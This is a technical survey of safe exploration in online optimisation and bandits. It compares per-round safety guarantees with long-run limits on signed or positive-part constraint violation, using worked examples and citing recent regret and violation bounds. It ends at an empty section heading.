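# Safe exploration under unknown constraints: keeping every action safe versus limiting average violation

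## What it means to explore safely, and the guarantees on offer

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials can do damage and the learner does not know in advance which. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Doctors face the problem when they raise the dose of a new drug without knowing what level is toxic, and engineers face it when they tune a controller on a robot that can crash. Some of the mathematical guarantees that researchers have proposed rule out any harmful trial, at least with high probability. Others only keep the harm small on average over a long run, so a method that meets them can still do harm many times.

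A machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 10 illustrates the terms. Higher settings produce more, but above some setting the machine overheats, and the learner does not know where that happens. In each round the learner chooses a setting, then observes how much the machine produced and how hot it ran. The constraint function g measures how far a setting is above the limit, with negative values for settings below it, so a setting x is safe when g(x) is at most zero. Suppose the limit is 6 and g(x) = x − 6, a formula the learner does not know. Then g(2) = −4 and g(9) = 3. The safe set, or feasible region, is every setting from 0 to 6. The safe seed is the settings the learner knows to be safe before it starts, which here is only 2.

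Regret measures performance as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed safe action. If the loss at setting x is 10 − x, and the best safe setting is 6, the lowest safe loss is 4 per round. A learner that stays at 2 for ten rounds loses 80 where it could have lost 40, so its regret is 40. To do better, it has to explore, by trying settings to learn about them, as well as exploit, by using the best setting found so far. A bad exploratory choice slightly reduces performance in most learning problems, but here it can destroy the machine.

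Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Even with exactly the right objective, such a robot can do harm because it acts on too little data. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, yet common exploration rules made no attempt to avoid danger. With epsilon-greedy, the learner explores by picking actions at random, and with R-max, it treats whatever it has not tried as promising. Exploring this way risks only a lost score in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter.

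Engineers often deal with this by hard-coding safe behavior. For example, they program the helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, overriding the learning algorithm. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubt that it would work for a system that runs a power grid.

### Why the difficulty comes from not knowing the limit

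If the learner knows that the limit is 6 and will not change, staying safe in every round requires no learning. It simply searches for the best setting between 0 and 6. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) calls safety under known constraints "straightforward", because one can check a choice before running the experiment. Classical online convex optimisation, the theory of repeated decisions with bowl-shaped loss functions, also works inside a fixed set of allowed actions (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*). No trial is dangerous, though the computation can be heavy when the allowed set has an awkward shape.

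Without the number 6, the learner can get information about the limit only by running the machine. Even the first round could then violate the limit unless the learner has a safe seed, a set of actions guaranteed to be safe. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, state that learning without any violation is impossible unless the learner starts with such a set. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, also assume that the learner starts with a safe action, and suggest that a company could use its current strategy.

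Besides a seed, the learner needs an assumption that connects settings it has tried with settings it has not. Suppose it measures g(2) = −4 and knows that each step of the dial adds at most 2 to the cost. Then g(4) is at most −4 + 2 × 2 = 0, and the learner can move to 4 without risk. If the cost could jump by any amount between neighbouring settings, even a thousand safe rounds at 2 would not show whether 3 is safe.

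### Cancelling and diluting violations

Now suppose the learner alternates between 2 and 9 for ten rounds. The five rounds at 2 contribute −4 each and the five rounds at 9 contribute 3 each, so the signed violation, the sum of g over all rounds, is −20 + 15 = −5. By this measure the learner has kept the constraint, since its average setting is 5.5, but the machine has overheated by 3 in each of five rounds. The positive-part violation, the sum of max(0, g), counts only those five rounds and comes to 15. The learner also has an incentive to alternate, because doing so gives a regret of only 5, compared with 40 for the learner that stayed at 2.

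Many papers call the positive-part measure "hard violation". Under this measure, a learner cannot make up for large early violations by playing very safely later, as *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains. It is also stronger than signed violation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) points out that any upper bound on hard violation is also an upper bound on signed violation, but the reverse does not hold in general. The bound carries over to signed violation because max(0, g) is at least g in every round.

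Whether rounds under the limit should cancel rounds over it depends on what is being limited. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, uses a measure between the signed and positive-part totals. It is the largest net overspend across any stretch of consecutive rounds, which Aggarwal interprets as the size of the reserve needed. If the dial drew on a battery, alternating 2 and 9 would need a battery of size 3, because each round at 2 refills what the last round at 9 took. Five rounds at 2 followed by five at 9 would need a battery of size 15, although the signed and positive-part totals are the same as before. The measure suits energy and credit, but Aggarwal adds that it does not suit settings in which every infeasible action is unacceptable. Toxic doses seem to be a clear example, because a low dose for one patient does not help another who received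 too much.

Positive-part violation stops safe rounds from cancelling unsafe ones, but averaging it can still make the harm look small. Suppose a learner exceeds a machine's temperature limit by 3 in 100 of 10,000 rounds. Its positive-part violation is 300, an average of only 0.03 per round, though the machine overheated as badly in those 100 rounds as it would have in a run of 200. A long-run constraint requires only that total violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average tends to zero. The best bounds that Aggarwal lists grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, this learner's total would reach 3,000 after a million rounds. The average would fall to 0.003, even though the machine would have overheated in 1,000 rounds if each violation were still 3.

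### From the weakest guarantee to the strictest

The table runs roughly from weak to strict, and applies each guarantee to a learner that alternates 2 and 9 without end.

| Guarantee | Requirement | Alternating 2 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final answer | The setting recommended at the end is safe | Passes if it recommends 6 or less |
| Small long-run violation, signed | The average of g tends to zero or below | Passes, with an average of −0.5 |
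| Small long-run violation, positive part | The average of max(0, g) tends to zero | Fails, with an average of 1.5 |
| Fixed budget of failures | At most B rounds break the limit | Fails at round B + 1 at setting 9 |
| Safe in expectation at each round | The expected cost of the learner's choice is within the limit in every round | Fails whenever it plays 9 |
| Safe at every round, with high probability | No action in the run breaks the limit, except with a small probability | Fails at the first 9 |

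The two ends of the table have confusingly similar names in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that look for good settings in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results. In constrained Bayesian optimisation, as Stenger and colleagues define it, only the final solution has to satisfy the constraint, and trials during the search may violate it. Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every trial to satisfy it. Both kinds of method observe noisy measurements of performance and of the constraint, and they differ only in which trials they may run to get them.

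Stenger and colleagues place a limited budget of failures between the two. In *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) motivate such a budget with a child who falls off a bicycle a few times while learning to ride, and with an industrial drill whose operators would accept some broken bits to drill faster. Methods with a budget of zero expand outwards from the safe seed and never cross an unsafe region, so they can miss a better safe region on the far side. If the dial were also safe between 8 and 8.5, a learner that starts at 2 and may never fail could not get there by small steps. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes the budget as trading safety for more efficient optimisation, which seems fair.

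A budget counts failures regardless of size, so a round at 6.1 counts the same as a round at 10. Since no setting on this dial exceeds the limit by more than 4, a budget of B failures also caps positive-part violation at 4B, however long the run, which makes it stricter here than a long-run constraint. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead tolerates a fraction of failures. This requirement is weaker because the number of failures allowed grows with the run. A tolerance of 1% allows 100 failures in 10,000 rounds and 10,000 in a million.

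Safety in expectation does not fit neatly into the order. Pacchiano and colleagues study it because they find that high-probability constraints often lead to overly conservative strategies. In their relaxed version, the learner chooses a probability distribution over actions in each round, and only the average cost under that distribution has to stay within the limit. A learner that tosses a fair coin between 2 and 9 has an expected setting of 5.5, so it meets the requirement in every round even though it overheats the machine about half the time. The requirement is stricter than a limit on expected signed violation, because a low expected cost in one round cannot offset a high one in another. It is not stricter than a failure budget, which this learner would soon exhaust.

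The rest of the order is more reliable. A learner that never breaks the limit stays within any budget of failures, has no positive-part violation, and can recommend a setting it has already played.

### Expected cost and actual cost

So far g(x) has been one fixed number for each setting. But a real machine runs hotter on some days than on others, so it matters whether the limit applies to a setting's expected cost or to each cost that occurs. Pacchiano and colleagues apply it to the expected cost. Their learner observes the mean cost of its action plus noise, and only the mean has to stay below the threshold. In safe Bayesian optimisation, Stenger and colleagues apply the limit to the noisy value itself in every trial.

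A setting can meet a limit on mean cost and still exceed that limit in many individual rounds, just as a drug with acceptable average toxicity can injure a particular patient. Suppose the cost at setting x is x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 6. Setting 5 keeps the mean below the limit, but about 16% of rounds at that setting exceed it. The learner would have to lower the setting to about 3.7 to reduce that share to 1%. No setting reduces it to zero, because Gaussian noise has no upper bound.

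The phrase "safe with high probability" can conflate three kinds of chance: the learner's random choice of action, the noise in the outcome, and the risk that misleading data have given the learner a wrong estimate of g. When Pacchiano and colleagues require the limit to hold with high probability, they mean the probability that accounts for a wrong estimate. Randomizing over actions no longer helps the learner meet the limit, because each action it plays must have a mean cost within the limit. An individual outcome may still exceed the limit.

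Noise also restricts what any algorithm can achieve. Aggarwal compares two situations that give the learner identical data. In one, the limit is fixed and the measurements of it vary randomly. In the other, the measurements are exact and the limit itself varies by the same amount. A cautious learner accumulates regret when the limit is fixed, while a bold one repeatedly breaks the limit when it moves. So when the learner does not know how the noise behaves, no algorithm can make both regret and positive-part violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The battery-style measure can still be controlled, because errors in both directions largely cancel in a running total.

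### Probability per round and probability per run

If each round has an independent 1% chance of breaking the limit, the chance of at least one violation in 100 rounds is 63%. In control engineering, an individual, or stagewise, chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at the next step, while a joint, or mission-wide, chance constraint limits the probability of any violation along the whole path. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) compares the two.

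By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. A learner that wants at most a 5% chance of any violation in 10,000 rounds can therefore allow each round a 0.0005% chance. This works whether or not the rounds are independent, but Cordiano and colleagues note that it can be conservative. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives a version of the same inequality, in which the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violating steps. If a learner violates the constraint in all 100 rounds of a run with probability 1% and in none with probability 99%, the expected number of violations is 1, so the inequality gives no useful bound, although the true probability of any violation is 1%. Violations in safe exploration may well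 cluster like this, because many rounds rely on the same estimate of g.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows how much data a joint guarantee requires. Its method trains a robot's policy, the rule that picks an action for each state, through a series of updates. If each update can go wrong with probability δ, then for a policy that starts out safe, the violation stays below a stated margin throughout K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ. With δ at 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 updates but 0% for 1,000, which is no guarantee. Making δ smaller as K grows keeps the guarantee useful and adds relatively few trial runs to each update, because the number required per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. If the joint risk is held at 5%, going from one update to 10,000 raises that number about threefold at most.

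## Online optimisation that limits total violation

Research on long-run constraints in online convex optimisation began as a way to save computing time. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2012), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, studied a learner that knows the safe set from the start but needs a lot of computation to stay inside it. They let the learner leave the set in some rounds, as long as total violation grew more slowly than the number of rounds. Later researchers applied the same idea to constraints that an adversary changes in every round, where some violation is unavoidable.

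In the basic problem, the learner plays T rounds. In round t it chooses an action x_t from a convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. It then sees a convex loss function f_t and incurs the loss f_t(x_t). An adversary may pick the loss functions, so a bound on regret must hold for every possible sequence. The usual method is online gradient descent, in which the learner takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss it has just seen. If the step takes it outside the allowed set, it moves to the nearest allowed point, which is called projection. With suitable step sizes, regret grows no faster than √T, and no algorithm has a better worst-case rate for general convex losses.

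Projecting onto a ball is easy, but projecting onto a complicated set is an optimisation problem that the learner has to solve in every round. If the action is a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, for example, each projection requires a full eigen-decomposition. Mahdavi and colleagues proposed projecting only onto a simple ball that contains the safe set, and satisfying the real constraints in the long run. They acknowledged that barrier methods, whose penalty becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set, could keep every action inside with √T regret. But those methods need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation in high dimensions, so they chose to allow violations in exchange for speed. The computation needed for projection still motivates new algorithms, such as *BAGEL* (2025), which avoids projections altogether.

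### A price on violation

Adding a fixed penalty for violation to the loss can fail to limit total violation. Suppose the learner wants to maximise x on the interval from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.5. If the penalty is 0.5 per unit of violation, each unit over the limit still adds 1 to the reward, so the learner goes to 1 and stays there. A penalty of 2 would work here, but it would fail if the reward were three times as steep. Mahdavi and colleagues proved that for any fixed penalty, some sequence of losses and some constraint make either regret or violation grow in proportion to T under online gradient descent.

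Their solution was a primal-dual method, which adjusts the penalty as the run goes on. Besides the action x (the primal variable), the learner keeps a multiplier m (the dual variable), which acts as a price per unit of violation. Each round has four steps:

1. Play x, and observe the loss and the constraint value g(x).
2. Move x a small step in the direction that reduces the loss plus m times g.
3. Project x back onto the simple set if it has left it.
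4. Add the step size times g(x) to m, but never let m fall below zero.

The multiplier m therefore rises when the learner breaks the constraint and falls when it stays under the limit. Mahdavi and colleagues also shrink m slightly in each round, because a very large m would make x change sharply from round to round.

The example can be run without the shrinking, with a step size of 0.5 and with x and m starting at 0. Each round replaces x with x + 0.5(1 − m), clipped to the interval from 0 to 1, and m with the larger of 0 and m + 0.5(x − 0.5). Both updates use the values from the previous round.

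| Round | Action x | Price m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.69 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The learner reaches the best safe action, x = 0.5, in round 2, but the penalty multiplier is still zero, so x keeps rising to 1. The multiplier then rises by 0.25 a round. In round 7 it reaches 1, which cancels the reward for a higher x, and x starts to fall two rounds later. The learner exceeds the limit in rounds 3 to 10. By round 11 the multiplier is high enough to bring x down to 0.28, and x then stays at 0 for four rounds until the multiplier has fallen. The learner exceeds the limit again in round 18. With this fixed step size, it repeats the cycle about every 15 rounds and never settles at 0.5.

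The basic method uses violations to correct the learner, so the learner has to break the limit before it can learn to respect it. Smaller steps make the correction slower. With a step size of 0.05, the constraint's multiplier would need 40 rounds at x = 1 to climb from 0 to 1. The step size in the theory shrinks like 1/√T, so longer runs have slower corrections. Ordinary projection, by contrast, would move x from 0 to 0.5 in round 2 and keep it there.

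By the end of round 17, the signed violation is only 0.07, and regret is −0.07 because the learner has earned slightly more than it would have by playing 0.5 throughout. The positive-part violation is 3.5. The Lagrange multiplier rises by at least the step size times g in every round, so the signed violation can never exceed the current multiplier divided by the step size. The positive-part violation has no similar bound, because every round under the limit lowers the multiplier again.

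### What the method guarantees for a fixed constraint

Mahdavi and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than √T and signed violation no faster than T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, these bounds are 100 and 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. The violation bound is looser because a learner that breaks the limit can do far better than any safe action. If R is regret and V is signed violation, their proof shows that R + V²/(c√T) is at most C√T, for constants c and C. If R could not be negative, V would be at most of order √T. But R can be as low as a negative multiple of T, so the inequality only limits V² to order T^(3/2), and therefore V to order T^(3/4).

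Mahdavi and colleagues also showed how to remove the signed violation entirely. The learner aims for a limit that is stricter by a safety margin of order T^(−1/4). In the example, it might aim for 0.4 instead of 0.5 over 10,000 rounds. If the run is long enough, the signed total ends at or below zero, but regret rises to order T^(3/4) because the best action under the stricter limit does slightly worse in every round. Single actions can still exceed the original limit, so their description of the algorithm as having no constraint violation is true only of the sum. When the safe set is defined by finitely many linear constraints, a different algorithm brings both regret and signed violation to order T^(2/3).

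In one version of the method, the learner knows only a ball that contains the safe set. Each round it measures the constraint at two points on either side of its action and estimates the slope from the difference. The rates, averaged over the learner's random choices, are the same as for the basic method. The method needs little change because the penalty update uses only the amount of violation and the slope at the current action, and so doesn't need a map of the safe set. The two measured points may be unsafe.

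For fixed, known constraints, Hao Yu and Michael Neely later cut the signed violation to a constant that does not grow with T, while keeping regret at √T. As Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, the result relies on Slater's condition, which requires some action to satisfy every constraint with room to spare. In the example, x = 0 satisfies the constraint with 0.5 to spare. A constant bound on signed violation still allows repeated violations. The cycling learner in the example would meet such a bound, because its signed violation never exceeds a few units, but its positive-part violation grows by about 2.9 in every cycle of 15 rounds.

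If the constraint stays fixed, the learner can satisfy it in every round. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) gives an algorithm that does this with √T regret, though it observes only the constraint's value and slope at the actions it plays.

### When an adversary sets the limit after the action

In a harder version of the problem, an adversary chooses a new constraint function g_t in every round, after seeing the learner's action. No learner can then guarantee that every action satisfies its round's constraint. Suppose actions are numbers from 0 to 1. If the learner plays 0.5 or less, the adversary announces that the action had to be at least 0.75. If the learner plays more than 0.5, the action had to be at most 0.25. When the learner moves into the quarter that is still allowed, the adversary repeats the process within that quarter, and so on. Every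 action violates its round's constraint, although at least one number satisfies all the constraints.

If the learner knew such a number in advance, it could play it in every round. But the safe seed of the previous section is safe only for a fixed limit, and here the adversary can rule out any action that the learner has found acceptable so far. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, therefore do not expect the learner to satisfy such constraints in every round, and the natural goal is to limit the total violation. In the example, if g measures the distance to the allowed quarter, the violations shrink by a factor of four each time and add up to at most 1. So even a constant bound on total positive-part violation does not limit the number of unsafe rounds.

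In *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026) describe the difficulty as a one-round delay. After each round, their learner finds a point that satisfies every constraint revealed so far, but it can play that point only in the next round, when a new constraint applies. The violation in a round is at most the steepness of the constraint function times the distance from the point played to the next one, so small movements between rounds keep the total violation small. Eliminating violation entirely requires restricting the adversary, as *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) does by assuming that the constraints change slowly.

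### Which safe action the learner competes with

Regret compares the learner with the best fixed safe action, but when the constraint changes in every round, "safe" can mean more than one thing. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) compared the learner with the action x that minimises the sum of f_t(x) over the whole run, among all actions for which the sum of g_t(x) is at most zero. They proved that no algorithm can in general compete with this action while keeping the growth of signed violation slower than T.

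Consider a run of 10,000 rounds with actions from 0 to 1. In each of the first 5,000 rounds, action x earns a reward of x and adds x to the total violation. In the last 5,000 rounds it earns nothing, and the adversary decides whether it subtracts x from the total violation in each round or adds another x. If it subtracts, playing 1 throughout earns 5,000 with no total violation. If it adds, only action 0 avoids a violation. The learner has to choose its first 5,000 actions before it knows which will happen. If those actions average 0.3, its regret is 3,500 in the first case and its total violation is at least 1,500 in the second. Whatever the average, these two amounts add up to at least 5,000, or half the number of rounds, so they cannot both be small.

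One response is to aim for less reward. Mannor and colleagues treated the best reward in hindsight as a function of how often the adversary makes each choice, and showed that a learner can attain the largest convex function that lies below it. With a single constraint, no strategy can guarantee more. Castiglioni and colleagues keep the original comparator but guarantee only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of its reward, where ρ is the margin in Slater's condition. With ρ = 0.5, the learner gets at least a third of that reward, minus a term that grows more slowly than T. Its signed violation also grows more slowly than T. In the example above, no action has any margin in the first half, so ρ and the guaranteed fraction are both zero.

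Another response is to require more of the comparator. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, require it to stay within budget over every window of K rounds, instead of over the whole run. Most recent work goes further and requires the comparator to satisfy g_t(x) ≤ 0 in every round. In the example, only the action 0 qualifies, so a learner that always plays 0 has no regret, and the impossibility disappears. Castiglioni and colleagues object that this comparator goes against the basic idea of a long-term constraint, since only the learner is allowed to balance its budget over time. The objection seems right for budgets but weaker for something like toxicity, because an action that harms people early and is harmless later is not a good standard.

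### Bounds on positive-part violation

With the stricter comparator, researchers could bound positive-part violation even against an adversary. By 2022 the best general result was √T regret with violation of order T^(3/4). *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) reduced violation to √T log T without assuming that any action satisfies the constraints with slack. Its algorithm also penalises violation, but the penalty weight grows exponentially with the running total of only the positive parts, so rounds that satisfy the constraint never lower it.

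The exponential improves the rate. As in the proof by Mahdavi and colleagues, the learner can get negative regret by violating the constraints, and regret can be as low as a negative multiple of T. In their proof, the square of the total violation V had to stay below about T^(3/2). With the exponential, up to scaling, exp(V/(2√T)) has to stay below about 4T, so V can be at most 2√T log(4T).

Sinha and Vaze's bound on total violation is informative only in very long runs. Suppose the action set has diameter 1 and no function has a slope above 1, so that no action can exceed the limit by more than 1. The bound is then about 4,240 for 10,000 rounds, or 0.42 per round, and about 61,000 for a million rounds, or 0.06 per round. These are worst cases, and the algorithm may do much better on ordinary data.

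The 2024 algorithm also has to know T in advance. In a run planned for a million rounds, it guarantees only that total violation after the first 10,000 is at most about 61,000, which is more than the learner could have accumulated by then. Sarkar and Sinha removed this weakness in 2025 by letting the sensitivity of the penalty change over time, so that after t rounds both regret and positive-part violation are of order √t, up to logarithms. Sinha and Vaze's *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, also from 2025, lets designers reduce violation by accepting more regret. For a chosen β of at least one half, regret grows like T^β and positive-part violation like T^(1−β), up to logarithms. With β = 3/4 and constants ignored, regret after 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 and violation would be 10.

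It was unclear whether violation has to grow like √T when regret does. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) point out in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* that the lower bound Sinha and Vaze proved in 2024 grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, not of rounds. They analysed a simple algorithm that Vaze and Sinha proposed in 2025, which takes a gradient step and then projects onto the set of actions that satisfy every constraint seen so far. In two dimensions, its positive-part violation is at most of order T^(1/3). Each violation means that the new constraint has cut off the learner's current point, and the cut has to reduce either the perimeter or the area of the remaining set. Since both are finite, there cannot be many large cuts. For 10,000 rounds, with the same diameter and slopes as before, the bound is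 about 86, far below 4,240. However, the learner has to project onto a possibly complicated set in every round, which Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the violation of this algorithm is constant in two dimensions. A few months later they refuted the conjecture in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026). Their adversary steers the learner around a series of shrinking circles, and each time the learner reaches a chosen point, a new constraint excludes that point. This happens about T^(3/4) times and causes a violation of about T^(−1/2) each time, for a total of about T^(1/4). In d dimensions the total is at least of order T^((d−1)/2d), which approaches √T as d grows. The result applies only to this algorithm, so a better one might still exist.

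Sarkar and Sinha showed in 2026 that, in any fixed number of dimensions, the same algorithm has positive-part violation of order √T, with no logarithmic factor, but the constant in their bound can grow extremely fast with the dimension. Sarkar and Chakrabartty get the same rate with a constant that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the dimension. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as sharply as some fixed quadratic, both regret and positive-part violation grow only like log T.

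Yu and colleagues study random constraints, where each round's constraint function is drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. The comparator only has to satisfy the constraint on average, so it is harder to compete with than one that has to satisfy every draw, and the adversarial results do not carry over. Their algorithm reaches √T regret and √T log T violation without Slater's condition, but the violation is signed.

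| Work | Constraint | Regret | Violation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Fixed | √T | T^(3/4) | Signed |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, stricter limit | Fixed | T^(3/4) | None | Signed |
| Yu and Neely | Fixed, with room to spare | √T | Constant | Signed |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | Adversarial | √T | √T log T | Positive part |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2025 | Adversarial | T^β | T^(1−β) | Positive part |
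| Balasundaram and colleagues | Adversarial, two dimensions | √T | T^(1/3) | Positive part |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty | Adversarial | √T | √T | Positive part |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty, strongly convex losses | Adversarial | log T | log T | Positive part |
| Yu and colleagues | Random draws | √T | √T log T | Signed |

In every result in the table, the learner knows the constraint function beforehand or sees it exactly after each round. Aggarwal adapts the penalty on violation to a learner that sees only noisy measurements of the constraint. The algorithm keeps a running total of observed violation, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and makes the penalty grow exponentially with the total. Regret is still of order √T, and the largest net violation over any stretch of rounds is of order √(T log T). With Gaussian noise, no algorithm with √T regret can remove that logarithm. Even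 if the learner knows that the noise is Gaussian and how large it is, either regret or positive-part violation must grow almost in proportion to T in the worst case.

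## When every round must be safe: a general algorithm and a proof that learning can be impossible

A learner that has to be safe in every round must use safe actions to learn which other actions are safe. Unlike the primal-dual methods, it cannot use violations to correct itself. Sridharan and Yoo give a general algorithm for this problem and prove that in some cases no algorithm can succeed. They apply the same tools to long-run constraints, so the two guarantees can be compared directly.

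In this setting, the constraint function is fixed, but the learner sees only noisy measurements of it. A round may begin with a context, such as a description of a patient, and an action that is safe in one context may be unsafe in another. The learner picks an action, then sees the round's loss function and a measurement of the constraint at that action. The measurement can be the constraint's value plus noise, or a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends on that value. Because the loss function gives the loss of every action, the learner needs exploration only to learn about the constraint. It knows a class of functions that contains the true constraint function and has a safe seed for every context. Regret is measured against the best policy that would have been safe in every round.

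A one-dimensional example shows how the algorithm works. Actions a run from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1 − a, so higher actions are better. The cost of an action is f × a, and the limit is 0.2. The true value of f is 0.25, so actions from 0 to 0.8 are safe, but the learner knows only that f is between 0 and 1. Since f is at most 1, actions up to 0.2 are certainly safe, and they form the seed.

### Bracketing the safe set

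After each round, the learner discards the constraint functions that fit the data badly. In Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm, a regression method predicts the constraint's value at each action. The learner keeps every function whose total squared distance from these predictions is below a bound, set large enough that the true function is kept with high probability.

Suppose the data leave f between 0.2 and 0.5. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe under every remaining function, including f = 0.5, so it ends at 0.4. The optimistic set contains the actions that are safe under at least one remaining function. If f were 0.2, the constraint value of action 1 would be exactly 0.2, which is still safe, so this set extends to 1. As long as the true f is among the remaining values, the true limit, here 0.8, cannot lie below the pessimistic limit or above the optimistic one.

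Actions in the pessimistic set are safe, but the best action may lie outside it. The optimistic set contains every safe action, including the best one, but it may contain unsafe actions too. The algorithm uses both sets in each round:

1. Discard the constraint functions that no longer fit, and compute the two sets.
2. Let an ordinary online learning method recommend an action from the optimistic set.
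3. Convert the recommendation into an action from the pessimistic set.
4. Play that action, and observe the loss function and the noisy measurement.

Sridharan and Yoo call the third step a mapping. In general, it turns one probability distribution over actions into another. For linear constraints, it shrinks the recommended action until the action is certainly safe. In the example, the recommendation is 1 and the largest certainly safe factor is 0.4, so the learner plays 0.4.

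### Trading loss for information

The safest actions can be the least informative. Suppose each measurement of the cost has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. To estimate f to within 0.05 (two standard errors), the learner needs 400 measurements at a = 0.2, 100 at a = 0.4 and 25 at a = 0.8. At a = 0 the cost is zero whatever f is, so no number of measurements is enough.

Sridharan and Yoo measure how informative an action is by its width, the largest difference between the costs that the remaining constraint functions give it. With f between 0.2 and 0.5, the cost of action 0.4 is between 0.08 and 0.20, so its width is 0.12. The width is only 0.06 at action 0.2, and 0 at action 0.

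Their complexity measure V weighs this information against the loss from playing safe. For a chosen exchange rate κ,

V = (loss of the action played − loss of the recommended action) − κ × (width of the action played),

where the mapping is the best one available and the loss function is the worst one possible. In the example, with the loss fixed at 1 − a, playing 0.4 instead of 1 adds 0.6 to the loss. With κ = 5, the information is worth 5 × 0.12 = 0.6, so V is zero. Playing 0.2 would add 0.8 to the loss for information worth only 0.3.

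For linear constraints, shrinking the action always keeps V at or below zero if κ is large enough. Sridharan and Yoo prove that the shrinking factor is at least b/(b + w), where b is the limit and w is the width of the recommended action. Here that is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. The learner therefore has to shrink an action a lot only when it is very uncertain about it, and then even the shrunken action is informative. The κ they need is the steepness of the loss times the size of the largest action, divided by the limit, which is 5 in the example.

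### What the regret bound contains

With probability at least 1 − 3δ, every action is safe and regret over T rounds is at most

V₁ + … + V_T + κW + L + √(2T log(1/δ)),

where W is the smallest value, over all α, of αT + 20 × Q × E(α)/α.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| V₁ + … + V_T | Loss from playing safe that the information gained does not pay for |
| κ | How much extra loss the learner accepts per unit of width |
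| W | A cap on the total width of all the actions played |
| Q | Total squared error in predicting the constraint |
| E(α) | How many times a new action can still be uncertain by more than α, given what earlier actions revealed |
| L | Regret of the online learning method when someone tells it which actions it may use |
| √(2T log(1/δ)) | Bad luck in the random choice of actions |

The eluder dimension E(α) is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the costs of the earlier actions never determine the cost of the next one to within some fixed margin larger than α. For linear functions, it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions times a logarithmic factor.

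The proof splits regret into two parts. The recommended actions contribute L, and they do well because the online learning method chooses from a set that contains every safe action. Replacing a recommended action with a safe one adds at most V plus κ times the width in each round. The total width grows slowly because whenever the learner plays an action with a large width, the measurement tends to rule out some of the remaining functions. The learner does not need to know the best κ in advance, because it can start each round with a large value and halve it for as long as V stays negative.

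The bound is loose as a numerical guarantee. Suppose Q times E(α) is only 10 and κ is 5, as in the example. Then κW is about 14,100 after 10,000 rounds, which is more than the learner could lose. After a million rounds it is about 141,000, or 0.14 per round.

In the example, a learner that always plays its pessimistic limit does far better. Suppose its estimate of f is always 0.25, with a margin of two standard errors. Its limit passes 0.4 after 9 rounds, 0.6 after about 27 and 0.7 after about 85, because higher actions yield better measurements. Its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 170. A guarantee for the whole run would need a wider margin, which would slow the learner down.

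Sridharan and Yoo prove that the online learning method their algorithm needs exists for general problems, but they do not construct it. Computing the best mapping can also be hard. For linear losses and linear constraints, they give an explicit algorithm with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. They leave for later work the case where the learner sees only the loss of the action it played.

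### The same problem with a long-run constraint

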